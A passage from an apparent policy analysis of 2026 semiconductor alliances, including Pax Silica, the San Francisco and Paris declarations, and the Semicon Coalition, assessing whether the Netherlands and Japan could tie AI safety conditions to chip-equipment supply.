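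The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, gave economic security and opportunities for Dutch companies as reasons (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). He signed while lobbying Washington against the bill to restrict ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU the same week (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Germany is also listed as a member (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Taiwan isn't a formal member, but it issued a joint statement with the United States on the declaration (Stimson Center, *All-In on AI*), so Pax Silica connects all five holders.

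The *Pax Silica Declaration* has loose terms, with no penalties and no safety conditions for AI developers. Signatories say they will reduce excessive dependencies, respond to unfair trade practices and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. They also promise to "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the technologies of the AI economy, which is the closest the text comes to the guarantee Forethought wants.

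That promise did not protect allies in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, including citizens of Britain, Japan and South Korea, all founding members. A State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible. Allies that want secure access would evidently need something more binding than the declaration.

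The separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which has 35 signatories, supports "pro-innovation" regulation and more investment in AI. This suggests that the signatories are less likely to impose safety conditions on chip supply. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said governments shouldn't approach AI mainly through restriction.

In November 2026, ten participants went further in the San Francisco Declaration, which called for coordinated efforts against economic coercion and for protecting technologies that could give hostile actors undue leverage over the signatories. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the ten as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. A Japanese or Korean threat to American developers would be hard to reconcile with the declaration.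 The signatories also proposed a working group on the security and resilience of "super intelligence", a term that some of them use simply to mean AI. The group could in principle discuss safety standards, but it is unlikely to plan pressure on American companies because the United States is a leading member.

### European backing and the Paris Declaration

The Netherlands has some European support for its chip industry. By September 2025, all 27 EU countries had joined the Dutch-initiated Semicon Coalition, but its priorities are industrial, such as investment and skills (Government of the Netherlands, *All EU countries join Semicon Coalition to secure technological leadership*, 2025). On 2 December 2026, France and the Netherlands reaffirmed that Europe needs to be "able to act independently" (Élysée, *Joint declaration*, 2026). Neither the coalition nor the declaration includes a promise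 to share the cost if the United States retaliates over a safety condition.

Two supplier countries, the Netherlands and Japan, have endorsed AI safety commitments without connecting them to semiconductor supply. They signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November 2026, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers promised to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and maintain ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

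Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States have not signed the declaration, and neither has xAI, the developer that a condition on Terafab would cover. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained about the declaration's lack of effective enforcement. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

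A supply condition could provide the missing penalty, and the Netherlands and Japan would make a strong pair because the Netherlands supplies EUV machines and Japan supplies photoresist. They could start by asking chipmakers that buy both to obtain auditors' statements from their largest AI customers. But Japan might first have to loosen the strict limits its law places on licence conditions. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing AI models. The Dutch would probably have to impose their own condition first and hope that Japan followed.
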